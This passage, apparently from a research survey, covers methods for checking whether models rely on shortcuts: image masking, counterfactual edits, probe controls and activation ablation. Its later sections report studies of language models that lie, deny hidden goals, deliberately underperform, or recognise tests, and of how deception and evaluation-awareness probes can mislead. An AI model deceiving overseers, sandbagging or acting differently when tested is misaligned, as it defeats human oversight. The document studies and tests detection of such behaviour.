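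One of the listed phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim about deductions from wages. A claimant would use it long before any ruling, so part of the 56.07 may be legitimate prediction. The list may also have missed phrases that do reveal the outcome. The summaries came from finished judgments, and human reviewers found language that revealed the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims. The score of 61.62 therefore shows that a model can do without these 200 phrases, but the model may still rely on other wording that reveals the outcome.

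In other settings the second and third experiments produce very different results. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained small language models to tell positive sentences from negative ones. In a set share of the training examples, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B classified 93.2% of ordinary test sentences correctly when trained without this cue, but 49.0% when the cue was in 99% of the training examples. The model could learn the task without the cue, but came to depend on it when trained with it.

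However, deleting the capitals still left a cue, because ordinary text is mostly lower case, which had meant "positive" in training. A model that relied on case would therefore have called nearly every test sentence positive. The damage also varied between runs. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples, Llama scored 69.6% at the same 99%.

### Hiding the lungs or the optic disc

Researchers usually remove a region of an image by covering it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. They trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the medically relevant region hidden, and on images that showed only that region. They made two versions of each mask, one following the region's exact outline and the other a rectangle around it.

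The X-ray results looked bad because networks that never saw the rectangle containing the lungs still had AUCs of at least 0.74 on all five conditions tested. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, networks trained and tested with the same kind of mask had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for every mask. A baseline that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts don't explain the results.

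Networks trained on whole X-rays also did better when the team hid the lungs than when it showed only the lungs. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because fluid can collect outside the outline of the lungs and one of the five conditions is an enlarged heart.

To check whether visible evidence remained, the team asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked images. In the images with the lungs hidden, the resident found 2 of 35 instances of disease. This suggests that the networks used something doctors don't, although the resident also found complete images hard to read without knowing how staff had taken them.

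The team then tested the networks on X-rays from another dataset, expecting any shortcuts to fail there. Networks trained without the lungs did poorly, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.63. But networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, and all of them were tested on whole images, which the networks trained on masked images had never seen. The low scores could therefore be due to failed shortcuts or to the change from masked to whole images.

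The results on the eye photographs seemed much more reassuring. The networks had to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors look for it by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre.

| Images used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, rectangle | 0.64 |
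| Disc hidden, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden, rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks had little or no useful information when the disc was hidden and performed well when shown only the disc, as we would expect if they used the right evidence. But while the size of the cup relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma, the disc's overall size is not.

Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks for the glaucoma images and left those for the healthy images unchanged. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0 for the network trained on the disc alone, so that network evidently responds to the size of the visible area. This may also be why the exact outline gave a better AUC than the rectangle. It is still unknown whether the network trained on whole photographs also uses disc size.

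The team used SHAP, a method that covers parts of an image in many combinations and scores each part by its effect on the output. The resulting attribution map highlighted the disc, but disc size and the cup-to-disc ratio are both found there, so the map could not show which of them the model used. It also highlighted the edge of the eye, where images from the three cameras differ.

### What a mask adds to the image

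A mask removes information, but it also adds a patch that the model has probably never seen in training. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) described the same problem in older image networks, which could give a wrong answer wherever a small mask was placed.

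A drop in performance after someone hides the lesion could therefore be a reaction to the black patch. The basic control is to hide an equally large region somewhere else. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses this control on models that answer questions about X-rays. One mask covers the area that a radiologist marked as showing the finding, and another covers its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The measure is

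share of correct "yes" answers that change under the first mask − share of correct answers that change under the second.

If the model reacts only to black rectangles, the difference should be close to zero. The mirrored mask matches the first in size and shape, but it may cover the heart or disease in the other lung. Trying several positions reduces that risk.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, used random masks instead. They trained networks on five image datasets in which they had deliberately linked the target to a proxy. They used attribution maps to help identify the regions associated with the task and those associated with the proxy. They then divided each image into 256 squares and covered 32 of them.

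Covering task regions nearly always reduced accuracy more than covering random squares did, so the task regions mattered to the predictions. Covering proxy regions had weaker and less consistent effects. In some datasets it widened the accuracy gap between groups, perhaps because the proxy and the intended feature overlapped in the image. Random squares are an imperfect control when the regions of interest form a block, because scattered holes damage an image differently from one large hole. Achara and colleagues consider such tests inconclusive.

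Some remedies reduce the mismatch between masked images and the training data. Researchers can fill the gap with plausible content or train the model on masked images, although training produces a different model from the one being tested. Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation and leaves the model unchanged. They fit a linear adjustment to the model's outputs so that predictions on masked inputs better match those on complete inputs. This can remove a general bias towards "healthy", but testers still can't tell whether a particular prediction changed because of lost evidence or because of the patch.

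The outline of a mask can also reveal the object it hides, as when a black patch is shaped like a pair of sunglasses. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that a standard image network used such outlines. The colour of the mask can also distort predictions. When the bird was blacked out, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much the shape of a mask reveals about an image's class. They used attribution methods to select the most important pixels in small photographs of ten kinds of object, then trained a network on masks that showed only where those pixels were. The network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. These masks were unusually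 informative because they came from a model that had already recognised the objects.

Rong and colleagues make the mask hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Masking with rectangles also helps, but a rectangle still reveals the size and position of what it covers. They also checked directly for leaks by training a classifier on the masks alone. If such a classifier does no better than chance, the mask's outline probably doesn't explain the result.

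Removal gives its clearest answer when researchers know in advance where the information is. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) used brain measurements corrected to reflect only one region. A network predicted the brightness of the left pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, with an R² of 0.74. Masking the pallidum reduced R² to nearly zero. Removal is usually less conclusive for diseases, which rarely affect only one region.

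### Editing one property

A *counterfactual edit* changes one property of an input and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. No part of the input is blanked out, so the result should look like an ordinary input. *RoentMod* does this for chest X-rays by combining two existing image generators. A user supplies an X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and gets back an X-ray of the same person with that finding added.

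The developers first had two radiologists check 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays. The radiologists, who did not know the prompts, judged about 93% of the images realistic. For six of the findings, the requested change was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The developers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they were visible in only 76% and 70% of cases.

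The team then gave pairs of original and edited images to four existing diagnostic models. Adding one disease also raised the models' scores for other diseases. Even in Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the tested findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The team concludes that the models treat signs of any illness as evidence for every illness.

This also complicates Oh and Jin's proposal. If adding pneumonia raises a model's pneumonia score, the model has responded to something in the edit, but adding a hernia might have raised the score too. To show that the model recognises pneumonia in particular, adding pneumonia has to raise the score clearly more than adding a hernia does.

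Edits often change more than one thing. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other prompts, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. The edited images, unlike the originals, had also passed through the generator, which may leave traces that radiologists cannot see. A suitable control would be to pass the original through the generator with a prompt for a normal X-ray and compare the result with the edited image.

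Retraining offers some indirect support for the developers' conclusion. When they trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays, its scores for diseases that nobody had added rose much less. It also did better on most real images, including those from hospitals outside its training data. On PadChest, its AUC for hernia was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for a similar model trained only on real images. This could be because the new model relied less on shortcuts, or because its training data included many more examples of a rare condition.

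Text is easier to edit cleanly, because a program can confirm that a word or pattern has gone. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule that a computer can check.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go along with a label in two separate parts of the data.
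3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the answer still holds.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

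They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs. Of ten patterns that predicted a label in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One pattern was an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with contradiction, but neither model passed the test for using it, which a proxy-only baseline would not have shown.

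A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer. The other six changed it, and a good classifier should then change its prediction, perhaps by nearly 100 percentage points. Six such edits in 100 could lower the average by up to six points, which is twice the threshold, so effects near the threshold are doubtful.

The edits also removed patterns that occurred together, so a measured effect may come from several of them. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test on a separate task, detecting toxic comments, while removing one pattern at a time, and nine of BERT's ten patterns still passed.

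On film reviews, the method found no shortcuts among the 13 word patterns it could test. The researchers had expected this, since words of praise are legitimate evidence that a review is positive. But the result was almost guaranteed, because an edit that deletes "brilliant" and keeps the review positive will usually add another word of praise. Even a classifier that only counts such words would therefore pass.

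### Varying how strongly a model encodes the proxy

Some proxies can't be removed from the input. A patient's age, for example, shows in the bones, heart and lungs, and it is also a real risk factor for many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead changed how much a network learns about age during training.

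One study gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting the patient's age from the same internal features. Rewarding or penalising success at this task to different degrees made the network encode age more or less strongly. The study trained 125 versions and measured, for each one, how accurately a probe could read age from the activations and how much the network's error rates varied with age among people of the same true status. This variation in error rates is a departure from the proxy-free null. If it shrinks as the network encodes age less strongly, the network was probably using age as a shortcut.

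Brown and colleagues tested this on effusion, using the original X-rays and two altered selections of them, and then on acne in photographs of skin. A negative correlation means that weaker encoding of age goes with more equal error rates.

| Training data | Average age gap, with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
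| Effusion, link with age strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The two altered datasets gave the expected results. As with the photoacoustic networks, a network could encode the proxy without relying on it heavily. The probe could read age about equally well from networks trained on balanced and biased data, but performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

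The acne result is harder to interpret. The network's errors varied greatly with age, but Brown and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that encoding age was the cause. They suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients. Yet the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Although the two results fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, the correlations differ too little to support opposite conclusions.

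The method requires a record of the proxy and the training of many networks. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much of the performance depends on it. Penalising the encoding of age can also damage other features. Brown and colleagues left out networks with an AUC below 0.8 for this reason, but milder damage could still affect the correlation. Later work has mostly used such training methods to prevent shortcuts. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares several of them on tasks that include detecting effusion with the patient's sex as the proxy.

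## Controls for probes of language models

Brown and colleagues used a probe to measure how strongly a network encoded age. Researchers also use probes to support more ambitious claims about language models, such as that a model can tell when someone is testing it, or that it knows it is lying. A linear probe works as follows:

1. Collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, and label them 1 and 0.
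2. Run the language model on each text and record its activations at one layer and one position, often the last word. This gives a long list of numbers, h.
3. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a probability. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Test the probe on texts that were not used for fitting.

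The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. Some researchers skip the regression and use the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction.

If the probe is right 99% of the time, the activations contain something that correlates with the label. That could be the property itself, but activations also carry information about a text's length, topic and layout. If the two groups of texts differ in any of these, the probe can use the difference as a proxy for the property.

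### Random labels

A powerful enough probe can also memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising the one for each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

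A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real labels right, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, so its high accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that had looked most selective on another test got 74.48% of the random labels right. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for such a score.

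Random labels control for memorisation but not for proxies. Suppose all the test prompts in a dataset are multiple-choice questions and all the real requests are chat messages. A probe that detects only the layout will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

However, a control task can target a proxy that the researchers have identified. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states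 at the same position, much as Spisak's full test shuffles diagnoses among images from the same scanner. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they rely on more than position.

### Tests and real use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Several groups have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' messages and have taken the probes' success as evidence of evaluation awareness, but the two kinds of text also look different.

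*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this with a crossed design, which varied context (test or real use) and format (benchmark or free-form) separately. The tests in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three collections of exam-style questions and word problems. The free-form examples of real use were users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For real use in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The free-form tests were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues.

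Length was another possible proxy, because the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the users' messages had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of users' messages from each range, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matching covered only those two sets; the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines were shorter.

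The probes used Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary users' messages, as in earlier work. The paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
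| MuTual opening lines | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Much like the model that reads only the scanner, the standard probe barely distinguishes tests from real use within either format. The other layers gave nearly the same results. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' messages in an academic tone but kept them in free form, the standard probe classified about 0% as tests, so it was responding to layout, not formality.

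Stray answers in the rewritten questions don't explain the result either. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

This is strong evidence that the usual training data can't separate context from format, but weaker evidence about what the model recognises. Real users seldom type questions with four lettered options, so the model may take a rewritten message for a test. A probe that correctly read the model's impression would then also classify the message as a test, even though it is labelled "real use". That label is based on where the request came from, which the model can't see.

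The paired probe's success is also hard to interpret. Every prompt labelled "real use" started out in ShareGPT, and every prompt labelled "test" came from one of four other datasets, so context remained perfectly linked to source even after it was crossed with format. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a fifth of the same pooled data, which had the same link. The probe could have learned which topics ShareGPT users ask about, how DeepSeek-V3 phrases a question, or how short MuTual's opening lines are. Those opening lines are also doubtful examples of test prompts, since a single line of dialogue contains little to suggest a test.

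Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. Neither probe classified any of them as a test, which makes this concern more serious. The model may have treated all 920 as real requests, or the paired probe may have learned something narrower than "this is a test". To find out, researchers could train a paired probe on some sources and test it on others, using new sources for both labels. They would also need to repeat the study on other models, since the results come from one fairly small model.

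### Properties that always agree

When two properties agree in every training example, the data can't show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

Suppose we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where we expect honest answers. In all of them, the secret bit equals the answer the game prescribes. A probe for the bit and a probe for the prescribed answer would learn from identical labels, so they are the same probe. A diagnostic network has the same problem if all its training images of patients came from one machine and all its images of healthy people came from another.

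With rivals, the bit and the prescribed answer are opposites. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative case, so

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the bit.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit in rival conversations. The same probe had an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the low score may show only that the probe followed the prescribed answer instead of the secret bit, and not that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

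In the rival conversations, the true bit and the prescribed answer disagree. Adding these conversations to the training data, labelled with the true bit, means that a probe that follows the prescribed answer gets them wrong. Using the speaker's role as well doesn't fix this, because a linear probe can't compute the bit by adding the prescribed answer and the role. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 also changed at random between trials, so the probe couldn't rely on the output letter. In all three training runs, probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival conversations.

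These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size. But adding only ally conversations could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the two labels agree in all of them. A bigger limitation is that the prompt contains the bit explicitly, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model represents as true.

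In another version, the model had to work out the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma 2 9B instructed to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe on the reinforcement-trained Gemma could decode it by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe detected the result of a computation. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't replicate the main experiment under harder conditions.

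Aliasing doesn't always produce a score below chance. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit. The training data don't determine which behavior a model learns, so different models can learn different ones.

The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have any.

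In ordinary data, two properties usually agree in most cases but not all. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so such a probe might detect that judgement instead. Lu asked four models maths questions and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The useful cases were correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

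Lu took the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers as the probe's direction. Each direction was computed on one subject and tested on the other, for eight tests in total. Although the probe was trained only on correctness labels, in all eight tests it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

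Here, training on data in which correctness and judgement disagreed did not solve the problem. Lu used all four combinations of the two to estimate a separate direction for each. When tested on the other subject, the judgement direction always had an AUC above 0.5 (0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness direction always scored below 0.5. These models may lack a direction for correctness that holds across subjects, or a difference of averages may be too simple a method to find it. Lu also selected questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how often probes go wrong in normal use.

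### The wording of the training prompts

Researchers can avoid differences in layout by building a probe from pairs of prompts that differ in only one phrase. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs, with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the probes separated users' ordinary chat messages from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. Format could still have helped the probes, because the chat messages and benchmark questions also differ in format.

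Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted how clearly the model's output showed awareness of being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was close to what random directions produced. But there was little variation to predict, since all 1,000 prompts were tests and a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

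Another problem is that a researcher could word such pairs in many ways. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six phrases that announce a test and six that suggest real use, and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same. Noël scored the direction from each pair on 400 other prompts, using a measure from earlier studies, the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer.

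Two published studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls as models get larger. Noël could get either result on four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) by changing the wording. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs.

With only four models, correlations vary widely by chance, and Noël calculates that random signs would often produce a similar mix of positive and negative correlations. Each pair gave much the same trend on separate halves of the 400 prompts, which is better evidence that the trend depended on the wording and not on which prompts were in the test. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

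The directions also differed. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because different wordings ranked the models differently, so testing on more prompts would barely help. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores imply. With the smaller differences measured on these four models, no number of wordings would be enough.

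The 400 test prompts were also easy to separate without a language model. A classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for tests and "write" for real use. This proxy-only baseline had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the test set and the probes were not. Even so, its result shows that a high score on these prompts is weak evidence that a probe detects anything more than vocabulary.

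Choosing the best layer also inflates the scores. Noël took the training pairs from one of the published studies and swapped the labels in randomly chosen pairs, so that the resulting directions meant nothing. Scored the same way, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values.

Deception probes depend on wording in a similar way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 of them on a Gemma model, varying the instructions, facts, layers and word positions. Each probe used a pair of instructions, such as "Pretend you are an honest person" and its deceptive counterpart. The choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other choice explained more than 2.7%. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the choice of pair explained 71.0%.

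On a dataset of lies told under pressure, the probe's AUC with the default instructions was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair after seeing how each pair did on the dataset, so a probe chosen in advance might do worse.

When a probe's score changes with the prompt's wording, the model's activations may have changed, or retraining on new data may have produced a different probe. Jayabahu separated these possibilities by testing 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes retrained for each wording predicted the secret bit in rival conversations with AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000. A single probe trained on one wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 without retraining.

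For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Both were perfect on new ally conversations, so ordinary validation could not have revealed the difference. But an unchanged probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu moved probes from the game that stated the bit to the game where the model had to work out the bit, one probe scored only 0.282, while probes retrained on the new game reached 1.000.

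### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

A deception probe could rely on many proxies in the text, such as contradictions, evasive phrases or instructions to lie. Researchers can rule out most of these by finding two identical answers, one honest and the other a lie. To tell which is the lie, they need to know what the model believes.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) explains why it is difficult to establish that a model trained to say something false is lying. If training makes a model say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the statement, or it may produce the words by reflex. In either case the label "lie" would be wrong, and the probe's success or failure would be little evidence of whether it can detect lies.

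Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours and kept conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. For example, one model believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Three detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie. On the trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

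*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better results on the same kind of model. The team trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Either reply can follow an honest or a deceptive answer. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed by reading only the reply or only the earlier answer. The team also balanced the data for length and number of messages.

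They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other goals. The team removed the written reasoning before the probe read the activations. The AUC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and was 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperformed at maths.

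Within a single model, the lies and the honest denials concern different goals, so a probe could tell them apart by topic alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore compared two models that both denied having the same goal, though only one had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The transcripts had the same structure and content, so nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by reading them.

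But the activations came from two differently trained models, which might differ in other ways. The eighth model provides a check on this. Its training made it recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and deny doing so. With free customers, it behaved normally. Only one of the four combinations of customer and topic therefore involves a lie:

| Customer | Denies favouring Bird Labs | Denies some other goal |
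|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | lie | honest |
| Free | honest | honest |

With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials of other goals, the probe flagged 94% of the Bird Labs denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The topic alone can't explain this difference, since it is the same for both types of customer. The type of customer alone can't explain it either, since the probe rarely flagged other denials to enterprise customers. The topic may have had a small effect, because the AUC for free customers was 0.75, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe might also detect denials that the model learned in training, whether or not the model believes they are false. That seems less likely, because the probe was trained on quite different falsehoods.

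The maths result is harder to assess. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. Adding an example of the behaviour to the conversation raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But researchers could defend any failed probe by saying that the model lacked the belief, so evidence about the belief has to come from something other than the probe.

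The probes also did no better overall than a much simpler method, which was to ask each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight models, the median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probes. Together, the two results make it more credible that the information is present, but they give little reason to prefer the probes for this task.

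In another test, the team chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. Both methods again gave nearly perfect results for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. Most of the consistent answers were presumably correct, so a probe that detected wrong answers would also have done well. In a test on politically sensitive questions, the AUC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model, but the deceptive and truthful answers differed in what they said, so a probe that detected this difference in content would also have done well.

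### Which controls a claim needs

The controls a probe needs depend on the claim. To claim only that a property is readable from the activations, a researcher needs to rule out memorisation and lucky choices of layer. Claiming that the probe detects awareness or deception requires ruling out much more.

| Other explanation for a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised its training labels | Train the same kind of probe on random labels |
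| The best of many layers was lucky | Score meaningless directions by the same rule |
| The probe reads vocabulary, length or layout | Use crossed data, and compare with a classifier that sees only the text |
| The probe recognises the source of the data | Test on new sources for both labels |
| Another property agrees with the target | Test on cases where the two disagree |
| The result depends on one choice of wording | Report results for several wordings, with both unchanged and retrained probes |
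| The labels misstate what the model believes | Establish the belief without using the probe |

No experiment on evaluation awareness can remove every surface cue, because a model can recognise a test only from its input. Researchers can instead train a probe on one kind of cue, such as benchmark layout, and test it on others, such as an implausible scenario or a remark that an evaluator is watching. A probe that works across unrelated cues is more likely to detect what they have in common. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers need to change the activations.

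## Removing and swapping activations inside the model

The two main ways to change a model's activations while it runs are to remove something from them or to overwrite them with activations from a run on another input. Researchers then see how the output changes.

The simplest way to remove a component is *zero ablation*, which sets its activations to zero. The component may be a whole layer, an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input) or a single activation. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the activations with their average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces them with the component's activations on another, randomly chosen input.

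Setting an activation to zero can mislead, as a black patch on an X-ray can, because the later layers may never have encountered that value. Using the activation's average is usually less strange, but a unit that is always at +1 or −1 can have an average of 0, which it never produces. Resampling uses the activation from another input, so the component really does produce that value, but it carries information about the other input and may push the model towards that input's answer.

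A component can also matter even if removing it does no harm. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that large language models have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is ablated. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the component.

### Erasing a proxy from the activations

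A proxy rarely has a component to itself. Information about the scanner, for example, may be spread over thousands of activations, so researchers look for the directions that carry it. If w is the weight vector of a linear probe for the proxy, scaled to length 1, they can remove that direction from the activations h:

h′ = h − (w·h) w.

Removing the direction a linear probe uses makes that probe give the same answer for every input, but a new probe may find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (2020) therefore repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance. Amnesic probing, also from 2020, uses this method to erase a property from a model's activations partway through a run. It then runs the remaining layers and compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

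*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated steps with a single formula, which removes all linear information about the proxy while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ),

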